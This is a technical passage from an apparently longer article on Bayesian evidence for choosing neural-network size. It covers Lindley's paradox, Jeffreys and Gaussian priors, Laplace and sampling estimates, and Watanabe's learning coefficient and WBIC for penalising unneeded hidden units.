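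Robert and Rousseau allow an exception for a parameter that has the same meaning in both models, because the same constant then appears in both evidences and cancels. In linear regression they give the noise variance the improper prior 1/σ² in every model. They give the coefficients a proper Gaussian prior with covariance nσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, known as Zellner's g-prior. Its precision matrix is the Fisher information divided by n, so the prior carries as much information as one observation. For a given σ, the large-sample formula with this prior gives BIC's penalty plus ½ŵᵀI(ŵ)ŵ, so BIC approximates the evidence under this proper prior when the fitted effects are small.

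Two regression networks could plausibly share an improper prior on the noise variance. Their weights are harder to match to each other, because adding a hidden unit changes the role of the other units.

### Lindley's paradox and Bartlett's correction

A very wide proper prior causes almost the same trouble, as in the earlier example of 100 measurements. Dennis Lindley made this vivid in 1957 by comparing the Bayes factor with an ordinary significance test. Suppose the measurements now average 0.25 instead of 0.3, which puts them z = 2.5 standard errors from zero. The two-sided p-value is 0.012, so a test at the usual 5% level rejects a mean of zero. The Bayes factor in favour of zero is the inverse of the earlier B₁₀:

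B₀₁ = √(1 + ns²) · exp( −(z²/2) · ns²/(1 + ns²) ).

| Prior width s | Bayes factor for a mean of zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 44 |

Only the narrowest prior leads to the same conclusion as the test, and the evidence is weak. Jeffreys described evidence against the null as "not worth more than a bare mention" when the Bayes factor is between 0.32 and 1.

The sample size and the prior width enter the formula only through ns². If the mean stays 2.5 standard errors from zero, a hundred times as much data has the same effect as a prior ten times as wide. Lindley made his point about the sample size. That same year, Maurice Bartlett noticed that Lindley had left out the length of the interval over which he spread his flat prior, and that this length makes the answer much more arbitrary, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*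 (2013).

The widest prior leads to a preference for zero because it spreads its probability over much larger means. With s = 100, half of the prior probability lies on means more than 67 away from zero, so the larger model gives very little probability to an average near 0.25. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out that the order of limits matters: a large enough average gives overwhelming evidence against zero if the prior width is fixed, but widening the prior while holding the average fixed eventually gives overwhelming evidence for zero.

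*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions one way to avoid this problem, which is to replace the exact null value with a small interval. One prior, even an improper one, can then cover both hypotheses. For a network, the analyst would test whether an output weight is negligibly small instead of exactly zero. The answer depends on what counts as negligible, which a user can at least judge.

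### Truncation keeps the problem

Truncating an improper prior makes the Bayes factor finite but dependent on the bounds. The Jeffreys-rule prior of the one-unit network is proportional to |a| times a function of b with a finite integral, so its integral over |a| ≤ A is proportional to A². Doubling A therefore divides the normalized density at every fixed pair (a, b) by four and lowers the network's log evidence by log 4, or 1.39 nats, even if the fitted a is far from the bound.

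The penalty for extra hidden units grows quickly with the number of inputs. In Lee's network with r inputs, the Jeffreys-rule prior contains a factor |βⱼ|^(r+1) for each hidden unit, so the volume grows like A^(r+2) per unit, where A is the bound on the output weights. With five inputs and fixed bounds on the input weights, raising A from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the log evidence by 7·log 100, or about 32 nats, for every hidden unit. This multiplies the odds against each additional unit by 10¹⁴, even though someone may have chosen the bound for numerical convenience. To judge such a comparison, a reader needs to know the bounds and see the Bayes factor recomputed with different ones.

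Some truncated priors are much less sensitive to the truncation range. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) studies the prior 1/|μ| for a mean μ, with |μ| restricted to values between a and b. Its normalising constant is log(b/a), so widening the range from 10⁻³–10³ to 10⁻⁴–10⁴ raises the constant by only a third. If the estimate stays a fixed number of standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor stays constant as n grows, until the values of μ supported by the data are near or beyond the edge of the range. A drawback is that the prior gives equal probability to every tenfold range of effect sizes, including effects far too small to detect.

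### The priors Jeffreys used for tests

Jeffreys set aside his own rule when testing whether a new parameter was needed, because he saw that an improper prior would not work. For a location parameter, he proposed a Cauchy distribution centred on zero and scaled to the noise. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau think later statisticians have overlooked this second kind of Jeffreys prior. Jeffreys' own practice therefore does not support using the square root of the Fisher determinant to compare networks.

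Jeffreys had two requirements for the Bayes factor. The first, described in *Informed Bayesian T-Tests* (2017), is that it should be 1 when the data are completely uninformative. The second is that it should go to infinity or zero when the data are decisive. The Cauchy prior, a Student t distribution with one degree of freedom, meets both, according to *baymedr* (2019), a paper on software for clinical trials.

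Jeffreys set the scale of the Cauchy prior to 1, while several current programs use 1/√2. In the example with an average of 0.25, the Bayes factor for zero is 0.59 with a scale of 1 and 0.44 with a scale of 1/√2. The scale matters, but far less than the choice between widths of 1 and 100. Bernardo objects that the Cauchy prior is rather ad hoc and does not generalise to more complicated problems. Networks are such a problem because their weights have no common natural scale.

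### Spending some data on the prior

Another repair uses part of the data to turn an improper prior into a proper one. In the intrinsic Bayes factor of James Berger and Luis Pericchi (1996), the analyst updates the prior on a small training sample and computes the Bayes factor from the rest. The arbitrary constant disappears because

p(D_rest | D_train) = p(D) / p(D_train),

and both evidences on the right contain it. Averaging over the possible training samples removes the dependence on any particular one.

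With a flat prior on the mean, one training observation is enough to give a proper posterior. If the 100 measurements scatter around their average of 0.25 as the noise model predicts, the averaged Bayes factor is 1.58 for the free mean over a mean of zero, or 0.63 for zero over the free mean. A Gaussian prior of width √2 gives almost exactly the same answer, so using this procedure is in effect choosing that width.

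Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor avoids selecting training samples. It divides the evidence by

∫ p(D | w)^b φ(w) dw,

where the exponent b makes the likelihood count as only a fraction b of the data. The constant cancels again. With b = 1/100 the Bayes factor for zero is 0.45, close to the result for a Gaussian prior of width one. With b = 2/100 it is 0.33, so the fraction is a prior choice in another form.

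Both methods need a proper posterior, so neither can repair a flat prior or the independence Jeffreys prior on the one-unit network. The Jeffreys-rule prior for standard normal inputs is easier to repair because, when the noise is known, one observation at a nonzero input makes its posterior proper. Robert and Rousseau consider such repairs too ad hoc to convince everyone.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, use a similar calculation to predict how well a trained model will do on new data. They start from the chain rule of probability,

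log p(D) = log p(D₁) + log p(D₂ | D₁) + … + log p(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁).

The log evidence is thus a total score for predicting the observations one at a time, each from the ones before it. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) credits this interpretation to Philip Dawid and sees an advantage over cross-validation, because no observation is used to predict an earlier one.

The early predictions depend almost entirely on the prior. In the mean example, the log evidence is 4.6 nats higher with a prior width of 1 than with a width of 100. On average, 4.0 of those nats come from predicting the first observation, and less than 0.1 comes from observations after the tenth. Lotfi and colleagues therefore drop the early terms and use the conditional log marginal likelihood, which is the log probability of the later observations given the earlier ones.

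This also removes most of the penalty on size. In a regular model, conditioning on the first m observations reduces the penalty per parameter from ½ log n to about ½ log(n/m). If m is 80% of n, the penalty is about 0.11 nats per parameter for any n, whereas BIC's is 3.45 nats at n = 1000. Conditional evidence is therefore poorly suited to finding the true number of hidden units, even if it works well for prediction.

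Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, has the same weakness. In experiments by Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, it did not favour a simpler true model strongly enough. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* responds that this is a known limitation of using the method in a way its developers do not recommend.

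### Laplace approximation

For networks, the usual way to estimate the evidence is the Laplace approximation, which MacKay introduced for this purpose. It replaces the posterior by a Gaussian at its peak, which leads to the log evidence formula that MacKay uses to set the prior width. Written in terms of the width s, the penalty in that formula for adjusting the weights to the data is

½ Σ log(1 + s²μᵢ).

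A direction that the data determine well (large μᵢ) adds a log-evidence penalty of about log(s√μᵢ), the logarithm of the prior width divided by the posterior width. The penalty is zero when μᵢ = 0.

In regression, analysts commonly replace the second derivatives by JᵀJ/σ², the Fisher information matrix of the whole data set. This calculation also needs the determinant that made the Jeffreys prior so hard to compute, but only at the peak instead of at every step of a sampler. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) made the calculation feasible for deep networks by approximating the matrix. The version that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal. Another, KFAC, treats the layers separately and writes each layer's block as a product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires storing two million numbers instead of 10¹². They conclude that evidence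 computed from the training data can be used to choose both weight decay and architecture, which helps when there are no validation data.

The Laplace approximation has weaknesses that affect model selection. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that it requires a true maximum, where the matrix is positive-definite. It can also mislead when there are many peaks. In an example from Lotfi and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean sin(w), and w has a uniform prior from −α to α. As α grows, new peaks appear at the same rate as the prior spreads out, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate keeps falling because it includes only one peak, and model selection based on it would therefore reject wide priors that the evidence does not rule out. Reparameterizing the weights also changes the estimate but not the evidence.

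### Bounds and sampling

Variational methods fit a simpler distribution to the posterior and return a lower bound on the log evidence. The bound is too low by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fitted distribution and the posterior, and this error can differ between models. In Odgers and colleagues' example with two equal inputs, treating the two weights as independent makes the bound 1.96 nats too low. The same method is exact for a model with only one of the inputs. Comparing the two bounds would therefore understate the larger model's relative evidence by a factor of seven.

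Sampling avoids a fixed shape for the posterior. The most direct method draws weights from the prior and averages their likelihoods, but almost all draws fit badly. If each of 71 weights has to fall within a tenth of its prior range, only one draw in 10⁷¹ is any use. Annealed importance sampling moves from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, and versions of it provide both upper and lower bounds. Robert and Rousseau prefer a method due to Siddhartha Chib where it applies. It rearranges Bayes' theorem into

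p(D) = p(D | w) φ(w) / p(w | D)

and evaluates the right-hand side at a single w, with an estimate of the posterior density from simulation.

Nested sampling, which John Skilling developed, turns the integral over the weights into an integral over one variable:

1. Draw N sets of weights from the prior.
2. Remove the set with the lowest likelihood and record that likelihood.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior, accepting only weights with a higher likelihood.
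4. Repeat until the remaining sets can add almost nothing to the total.

Each round multiplies the remaining prior probability by about e^(−1/N). The evidence is the sum of the recorded likelihoods, each multiplied by the prior probability removed in that round, plus a small remainder. The method starts with draws from the whole prior, so it can find several peaks, but the prior must be proper.

The method needs roughly NH rounds, where H is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, and its error in the log evidence is about √(H/N). If the plausible range of each of 71 weights shrinks tenfold from prior to posterior, H is about 163 nats. With N = 500, the method then needs about 80,000 rounds and has an error of about 0.6 nats. Step 3 is the hard part, because in many dimensions it is difficult to find better weights without distorting the prior. The method therefore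 suits small networks, such as those in the house-price study discussed later. Lotfi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that sampling methods had not yet succeeded in estimating the evidence of networks with millions of weights.

### Does the evidence predict generalisation?

Choosing the network with the highest evidence may yield one that predicts poorly, even if the evidence is computed exactly. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas a user wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data. A vague prior can give low evidence and still lead to a posterior that predicts very well after a few observations.

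One experiment compared a model of order 9 with one of order 3 on 100 noisy points generated from a sum of sine and cosine waves up to order 9. The larger model predicted better once it was trained on about 50 points, but the evidence, computed exactly, was higher for the smaller model until the number of points, n, reached 297. At n = 100, the log evidence was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9.

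The prior is partly responsible. They drew the true coefficients of order k with standard deviation 1/k², but both models used a prior width of 1, which is 81 times too wide at order 9. When they gave the larger model the correct widths, it did well on both small and large samples and had the higher evidence. The experiment is therefore as much a reason to choose prior widths carefully as it is to be cautious about the evidence.

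They also compared 25 image-classification networks of different depths and widths, using Laplace estimates of the evidence. With a prior width of 0.1, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. At widths of 3.2 and 32 the correlation became increasingly negative, although the prior width had little effect on accuracy. In the Laplace formula, widening the prior from 0.1 to 32 can lower the log evidence by nearly 6 nats for every well-determined weight. This is Bartlett's point applied to each weight, so the log evidence falls much further for large networks than for small ones.

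Choosing the width by maximising the evidence restored a positive correlation across all 25 networks, but with one width for the whole network, the correlation remained negative among the plain convolutional networks. Conditional evidence correlated positively with accuracy at small and large widths, though the largest convolutional networks, which were overconfident, did not fit the pattern well.

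*Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023) and a longer article on the same subject, *On Bayesian Model Selection*, question whether conditional evidence adds anything to an ordinary validation set. The longer article reports an error in the code for the first version of the network experiment. The code scored the held-out images separately, which gives the validation loss, whereas conditional evidence scores them jointly, so that each image can improve the prediction of the next. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the experiment and found the same qualitative result. They also replied that most of their other experiments used exact calculations, and that they had never proposed conditional evidence as a replacement for cross-validation.

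In the article's comparison of the old and new plots, the simpler method, validation loss with predictions averaged over the posterior, still tracked test accuracy better than the corrected conditional evidence did. For many networks, the estimated conditional evidence was almost identical to the validation loss of a single trained network, which suggests that the Laplace samples captured little of the joint dependence. The comparison relies partly on inspecting the plots by eye, so it does not settle how exact conditional evidence would perform.

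No criterion was reliable in the article's own test, a linear regression with 64 inputs and three settings of the prior width and noise. The evidence did not identify the best of the three models. Conditional evidence, computed by predicting the second half of the data from the first, identified it only after about 400 of the 500 observations. With unlimited data, all these criteria rank models the same way if the models differ in their best achievable loss, but flexible networks may need far more data than is available.

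A validation set is the safer guide for choosing a network that predicts well, when there are enough data to spare. The case for the evidence is stronger when the aim is to find the model's true structure. Lotfi and colleagues themselves recommend it for comparing fixed hypotheses. They note that it can recover the true dimension of a linear subspace hidden in noisy data, whereas maximum likelihood always selects the largest dimension available.

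## How each prior penalises hidden units that are not needed

The large-sample formula for the evidence breaks down when a network has more hidden units than the true function needs. Suppose the true function is zero and the model is the one-unit network f(x) = a·tanh(bx). The model matches the true function whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and these weights form a cross. The Fisher determinant is zero everywhere on the cross, so the last term of the formula, log(φ/√det I), is infinite there. The likelihood also has two long ridges that cross at the origin, instead of the single bell-shaped peak that the formula assumes, and more data make these ridges narrower without shortening them.

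The reasoning behind the formula still works. Let K(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's distribution at weights w from the true distribution. With n observations, the likelihood of w is roughly exp(−nK(w)) times the likelihood of the true distribution. This factor is close to one if K(w) is well below 1/n and negligible if K(w) is far above it. The evidence is therefore roughly the likelihood of the true distribution times the prior probability that K(w) ≤ 1/n. The penalty on a network depends on how fast that probability shrinks as n grows.

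### The learning coefficient

The prior probability of all weights with K(w) ≤ ε is denoted v(ε). In a regular model, K is quadratic near its minimum, so these weights fill an ellipsoid whose radius in each of d directions is proportional to √ε. Hence v(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2), and at ε = 1/n, −log v(ε) equals the BIC penalty, (d/2) log n, plus a constant.

In a singular model the set can have a far more complicated shape, but Watanabe proved that its prior probability still follows a simple law. For small ε,

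v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number from 1 to d. Setting ε = 1/n and taking logarithms gives the penalty

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

which one subtracts from the log-likelihood of the true weights. What remains is a random term that does not grow with n. A small λ means that the prior gives a lot of probability to weights that nearly reproduce the truth. Since K measures distance from the truth, λ depends on the true distribution as well as on the network and the prior.

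### The one-unit network when the truth is zero

To find λ, Watanabe uses the function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

If v(ε) grows like ε^λ, this integral contains ∫ t^z · t^(λ−1) dt from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(z + λ) and has a pole at z = −λ. Each factor of log(1/ε) in v raises the power of 1/(z + λ) by one. So the first pole to the left of zero gives λ, and its order gives m.

Near the origin, the one-unit network has K ≈ ½a²b². The factor ½ does not affect λ. With a flat prior on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, and leaving out constants,

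∫∫ (a²b²)^z da db = (2/(2z + 1))².

This has a pole at z = −1/2, and the square makes the pole order 2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A Gaussian prior gives the same values because its density near the origin lies between two positive constants.

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to |a||b|³ near the origin. The integral becomes

∫∫ (a²b²)^z |a||b|³ da db = 2/(2z + 2) · 2/(2z + 4).

Now the first infinity is at z = −1 and is of first order, so λ = 1 and m = 1, which give the regular penalty for two weights.

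One can get both results without the zeta function by integrating over a first. Under a positive prior, this leaves a factor proportional to 1/(√n·|b|), the same 1/|b| that made the posterior improper under a flat prior. A proper prior on a stops the growth once |b| falls below about 1/√n. The integral over the remaining values of b is proportional to log n, so the evidence relative to the truth behaves like (log n)/√n. Under the Jeffreys prior, the integral over a is

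∫ |a| exp(−na²h/2) da = 2/(nh), with h = E[tanh²(bx)],

which is proportional to 1/n for every nonzero b.

At n = 1000, leaving constants aside, the penalty for the unneeded unit is 1.5 nats under a positive prior and 6.9 nats under the Jeffreys prior. An empty network, with no hidden units, has no weights and therefore no penalty. These penalties alone give a Bayes factor in favour of the empty network of about 5 under the positive prior and 1000 under the Jeffreys prior. By the formula, reaching 1000 with a positive prior would take about 400 million observations.

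### Watanabe's theorems

Watanabe's 2000 results cover networks of any size. He assumes the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, which holds for tanh and logistic units but not for ReLU units. He also assumes the prior is confined to a compact set, so every weight is bounded. This barely changes a Gaussian prior, because its tails contain little probability. The Jeffreys prior for these networks has to be truncated anyway, and the bounds then enter the constant term of the penalty.

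If the truth is inside the model, a positive prior gives λ of at most d/2. The reason is that K is smooth, never negative, and zero at the true weights. Near them it can rise no faster than some constant times the squared distance. The set where K(w) ≤ ε therefore contains a ball with a radius proportional to √ε, and a positive prior gives that ball a probability proportional to ε^(d/2). Any other weights in the set can only lower λ. (Watanabe's outline of the proof compares K with a quadratic that is "smaller", but the argument needs a larger one.)

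Under the Jeffreys prior, λ is at least d/2, and if λ = d/2 then m = 1. Intuitively, this prior measures volume in the space of distributions, so a large set of weights that all give the same distribution gets no extra probability. The proof uses the prior's invariance to switch to coordinates in which K is a product of powers, then shows that the Fisher determinant falls quickly enough near the singular points for the bound to hold.

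Watanabe proved that the Jeffreys prior gives exactly λ = d/2 and m = 1 for a three-layer perceptron, which has one hidden layer. Suppose the network has M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, each with M input weights, a bias and N output weights, so that d = H(M + N + 1). Suppose also that the true function is zero, and multiply all the output weights by a small factor α. Then K shrinks like α² and the volume of the output weights shrinks like α^(NH). The square root of the Fisher determinant shrinks like α^((M+1)H), because every derivative with respect to an input weight or bias is multiplied by that unit's output weights. The prior probability is therefore proportional to α^d, which is ε^(d/2) when α = √ε.

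For a positive prior, let H₀ be the number of hidden units the truth needs. Watanabe's bound is

λ ≤ ½ [ H₀(M + N + 1) + (H − H₀) · min(M + 1, N) ].

The penalty covers all the weights of a needed unit, but for a spare unit it covers only the weights that must be zero to switch the unit off. These can be either its N output weights, which leaves the input side free, or its M + 1 input weights and bias, which leaves the outputs free. The option with the smaller penalty determines the bound.

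For example, suppose a network has 2 inputs, 2 outputs and 10 hidden units, and the true function needs 6 hidden units. Each hidden unit has five weights. With n = 200 observations, log n is 5.3.

| Prior | λ for each needed unit | λ for each spare unit | Penalty for the four spare units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 2.5 | 2.5 | 53 nats |
| Positive | 2.5 | at most 1 | at most 21 nats |

The true penalty under a positive prior may be lower than Watanabe's bound, because he derived the bound from a partial analysis of the singularities. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives the exact learning coefficient for a three-weight network whose divergence is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. The coefficient is 3/4, half the value of 3/2 for a regular model with three weights.

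### Selection and prediction

The learning coefficient also determines how well the Bayesian average of the network's predictions performs. By the chain rule, the loss on the next observation is the increase in the negative log evidence when that observation arrives. The expected loss therefore exceeds that of the true distribution by about λ/n when m = 1. For the ten-unit network and 200 observations, this excess is 0.125 nats per prediction under the Jeffreys prior and at most about 0.095 under a positive prior. For the one-unit network at n = 1000, it is 0.0010 nats under the Jeffreys prior and about 0.0004 under a positive prior, where the multiplicity lowers it further.

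Watanabe concludes from these penalties that positive priors suit prediction and the Jeffreys prior suits selection, where its advantage is reliability. Under either prior, the penalty for spare units grows with n, so the evidence eventually favours the smaller network. But random fluctuations in the log evidence are at least as large as a margin of 1.5 nats, while they usually don't reverse a margin of 6.9 nats.

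To leading order, the Jeffreys prior's heavier penalty on unneeded hidden units does not make it more likely than the Gaussian prior to miss units that are real but weak. When the truth uses a unit, both priors penalise all five of its weights in full. In the example, the larger network must fit better by about 13 nats to win under either prior. The priors differ in how strongly they favour the smaller network when the extra unit is useless. Constant terms can still change this comparison, especially those from the truncation bounds of the Jeffreys prior.

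The advantage in prediction comes from averaging over the posterior. Watanabe notes in his 2022 review that in singular models, maximum likelihood gives a lower training loss than the Bayesian method but a higher loss on new data.

### When the truth is outside the model

Real data seldom come from a network of tanh units. Let E(k) be the expected loss per observation, in nats above that of the truth, of the best approximation with k hidden units. For a network with H units and a positive prior, Watanabe proved that the average negative log evidence exceeds that of the truth by at most

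min over k of [ n·E(k) + λ(k) log n ] + constant,

where λ(k) is the bound above with k in place of H₀. The network is charged as though it used k units and left the rest spare, with k chosen to make the total smallest.

In the network with two inputs and two outputs, the penalty for a unit that is used is 1.5 log n larger than for one left spare. At n = 200 the difference is 7.9 nats, so an extra unit is worth using if it improves the fit by 0.04 nats per observation. At n = 20,000 an improvement of 0.0007 nats per observation is enough. The effective size of the network therefore grows with the amount of data, without the analyst having to choose it. This supports Neal's advice to use many hidden units, although every spare unit still adds some penalty.

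Watanabe has no matching theorem for the Jeffreys prior. If its d/2 penalty also applied here, the penalty would be the same for every k, and leaving units idle would not reduce it. In his 2012 paper, he recommends the Jeffreys prior if some finite model contains the truth and the main purpose is to find that model. He calls it inappropriate if no finite model contains the truth. In that case, no number of hidden units is correct, so the prior loses its advantage in selection.

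The bound on the evidence implies a bound on prediction error only if that error has a regular large-sample expansion, which Watanabe assumes. The exact formula with λ and m requires a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio, which he says generally fails when the model is singular and does not contain the true distribution.

### Does the prior matter when n is large?

A comparison rule in Watanabe's 2022 review limits when the choice of prior can change the learning coefficient λ. If one prior density is at least a positive constant times another, its λ is no larger. Two densities whose ratio stays between two positive constants therefore have the same λ, as do any two Gaussian priors on a bounded set of weights, whatever their widths. To change λ, a prior has to vanish or diverge somewhere on the set of true weights, and the Jeffreys prior vanishes at exactly the singular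 points. This reconciles Watanabe's result for the Jeffreys prior with accounts of singular learning theory that call the prior irrelevant in the limit of large n, apart from mild conditions.

A prior that vanishes on only part of the set may leave λ unchanged. Suppose the one-unit network has a prior proportional to |a|^p near a = 0 and flat in b. The integral over a is then infinite at z = −(p + 1)/2, while the one over b is still infinite at z = −1/2. For any positive p, the prior is zero along the arm a = 0 of the cross, but λ stays at 1/2 and only the multiplicity drops, from 2 to 1. With p = −1/2, the density is infinite at a = 0 but still integrable, and λ falls to 1/4. Watanabe reports a similar effect in mixture models with a Dirichlet prior on the mixing proportions, where λ changes as the prior's hyperparameter crosses a threshold.

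The independence Jeffreys prior has no zeros on the cross, so once truncated it behaves like a positive prior and gives the one-unit network λ = 1/2 and m = 2. It therefore does not penalise unneeded units in full.

Priors with the same λ can give very different evidence at any given sample size. For f(x) = abx, which has the same cross, one can average exp(−nK) exactly over Gaussian priors on both weights. The table compares the resulting penalties, in nats, with log n, the leading term of the penalty under the Jeffreys prior of the one-unit network.

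| n | Gaussian, s = 1 | Gaussian, s = 10 | log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

With n = 1000 observations, increasing the Gaussian prior's width from 1 to 10 raises the penalty on a spare unit by 3.9 nats, bringing it close to log n. A wide Gaussian can therefore penalise a spare unit about as heavily as the Jeffreys prior does, but this effect is unrelated to singularities. Widening the Gaussian would also raise the penalty on a needed unit, because the width affects the constant term whether or not the unit is needed.

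### Estimating the penalty from data

λ depends on the unknown true distribution, so an analyst cannot look it up for a given data set. Watanabe (2012) introduced the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which does not require knowing λ. To compute WBIC, the analyst raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, samples from the resulting posterior, and averages the negative log-likelihood of the whole data set over the samples.

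The choice of β follows from the law for v(ε). If we ignore noise and the multiplicity, the density of t = K(w) under the tempered posterior is proportional to t^(λ−1)·exp(−nβt). This is a gamma distribution, and the average of nt under it is λ/β. Setting β = 1/log n makes this average λ log n, which is the required penalty. At n = 500, β is about 1/6, so each observation counts about a sixth as much as in the ordinary posterior. A single sampling run at this temperature replaces the long series of intermediate distributions that other methods need.

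Watanabe tested WBIC on networks with six inputs, six outputs and one to six linear hidden units, a model statisticians call reduced-rank regression. The true network had three hidden units, and the prior was Gaussian with a width of 10. The test used 100 data sets of 500 observations each. WBIC is lower for better models.

| Hidden units | Theoretical λ | Average estimate of λ | WBIC above the value for three units |
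|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 17,829 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.93 | 3,018 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 14.69 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 15.74 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 17 | 16.53 | 16.6 |

WBIC chose three units every time. A positive prior can therefore select the right size, even though the penalty for the fourth unit averaged only 6.8 nats, against 37 under BIC for its 12 weights. But leaving out a needed unit worsened the score by thousands of nats, so that mistake was easy to avoid and the experiment shows little about weak units. The Jeffreys prior could not have been tested without a change of parameters, because linear units can be rescaled like ReLU units, which makes the determinant of the Fisher information matrix zero everywhere.

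WBIC reproduces the λ log n term but not the constant terms, which include the effect of the prior's width. In the earlier example of 100 measurements, widening the prior from 1 to 100 lowered the log evidence by 4.6 nats, but it changes WBIC by only 0.1. Comparing networks by WBIC therefore avoids an accidental penalty for a wide prior, but it no longer compares the evidence under the stated prior.

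Another criterion, the singular BIC, replaces d/2 in BIC with an estimate of λ. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) gives it as the negative log-likelihood at the best fit plus λ̂ log n. It requires no sampling, but someone must already have derived λ for each combination of model and true distribution. The 2012 paper warns against using the best fit in place of the true weights. In a regular model, the log-likelihood is on average about d/2 nats higher at the best fit than at the true weights. In a singular model the gap is much larger, so the criterion can penalise large networks too little.

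One can also estimate λ itself by computing WBIC at two temperatures and dividing the difference by the difference in 1/β. Watanabe used this method for the table. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, object that there is no established rule for choosing the temperatures. They instead subtract the training loss of the Bayesian prediction, summed over the data, from WBIC and divide by log n. In tests on a normal model and on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, their estimates had lower bias and variance than those of two earlier methods. The errors of all three methods shrink only like 1/√log n. Going from a thousand observations to a million reduces that factor from 0.38 to 0.27.

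### A code that charges λ log n

Description length also helps explain why the two priors penalise unneeded hidden units differently. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) imagine a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture. The sender first transmits the name of one distribution the network can produce, chosen from a finite grid, and then transmits the data in a code based on that distribution. A finer grid allows a better match to the data but makes the name longer. The best grid spacing, measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, is proportional to 1/n.

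They give short names to distributions that occupy a lot of weight space. If V is the volume of weights within ε of a distribution, its name has length log(total volume / V). With ε proportional to 1/n, the message exceeds the ideal length by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that does not grow. This is the penalty of a positive prior, as one would expect, since the name lengths come from a flat prior on a bounded set of weights. The theorem assumes that the truth is inside the model and that the data come from a finite set of symbols, none of which the model gives a probability close to zero.

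Urdshals and colleagues contrast this with a uniform distribution over the model's distributions, for which one would use the Jeffreys prior in the regular case. A uniform code gives every distribution on the grid a codeword of the same length. By Balasubramanian's count, there are on the order of n^(d/2) distinguishable distributions, so each codeword has length about (d/2) log n. For the one-unit network, the zero function's codeword is then as long as any other function's. The weight-volume code gives the zero function a much shorter codeword because a cross-shaped set of weights produces it.

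### Local learning coefficients

Computing λ for a large network requires all the weights that reproduce the truth, which nobody can list. Researchers instead use the local learning coefficient, which applies the same volume law to a small neighbourhood of the trained weights w*. To estimate it, they sample from

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ),

where Lₙ is the average training loss, and multiply the average increase in loss over Lₙ(w*) by nβ.

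The second term in the exponent is a Gaussian prior, but its centre is the trained network instead of zero. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, describe it as a soft constraint that keeps the samples near w*. It expresses no belief about the weights. The strength γ does affect the answer. In a quadratic bowl whose curvatures are μᵢ, the estimate works out as

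½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ),

which is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with γ in the role of 1/s². Too large a γ hides directions that the data do determine, and too small a γ lets the sampler wander off. Because the prior is positive at w*, the method estimates the coefficient for positive priors and provides no information about the Jeffreys penalty.

Urdshals and colleagues compared such estimates with how well networks can be compressed. They used published snapshots from throughout the training of the Pythia language models, which had up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. Networks with larger estimated coefficients needed more values, and the relationship was close to linear over a wide range of snapshots (R² = 0.98).

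This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of large networks, but not a precise test of the theory. Urdshals and colleagues derive that the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, is proportional to λ, but they report that the number of values itself is linear in λ. Their fits also leave out some snapshots. Both quantities rise during training, so they would show some correlation even if the link were weak. The researchers also note that the estimates are sensitive to settings such as γ and probably differ from the true coefficients.

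### Does gradient training follow these penalties?

All the theorems concern Bayesian averaging, but most networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which follows noisy estimates of the gradient computed from small batches of data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent with weight decay approximates sampling from a tempered posterior under a Gaussian prior. The conditions are small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and gradient noise whose covariance changes slowly with the weights. The temperature is proportional to the step size divided by the product of the batch size and the number of examples.

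Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied how such noise can move the weights along the set of perfect fits once the training loss has reached zero. Larsson divides this set into strata according to λ and the multiplicity m, and derives a candidate for the motion when the step size is very small. In this candidate, the weights move towards strata with smaller λ or, where λ is equal, higher m, and the pull grows without bound as they approach the more singular stratum.

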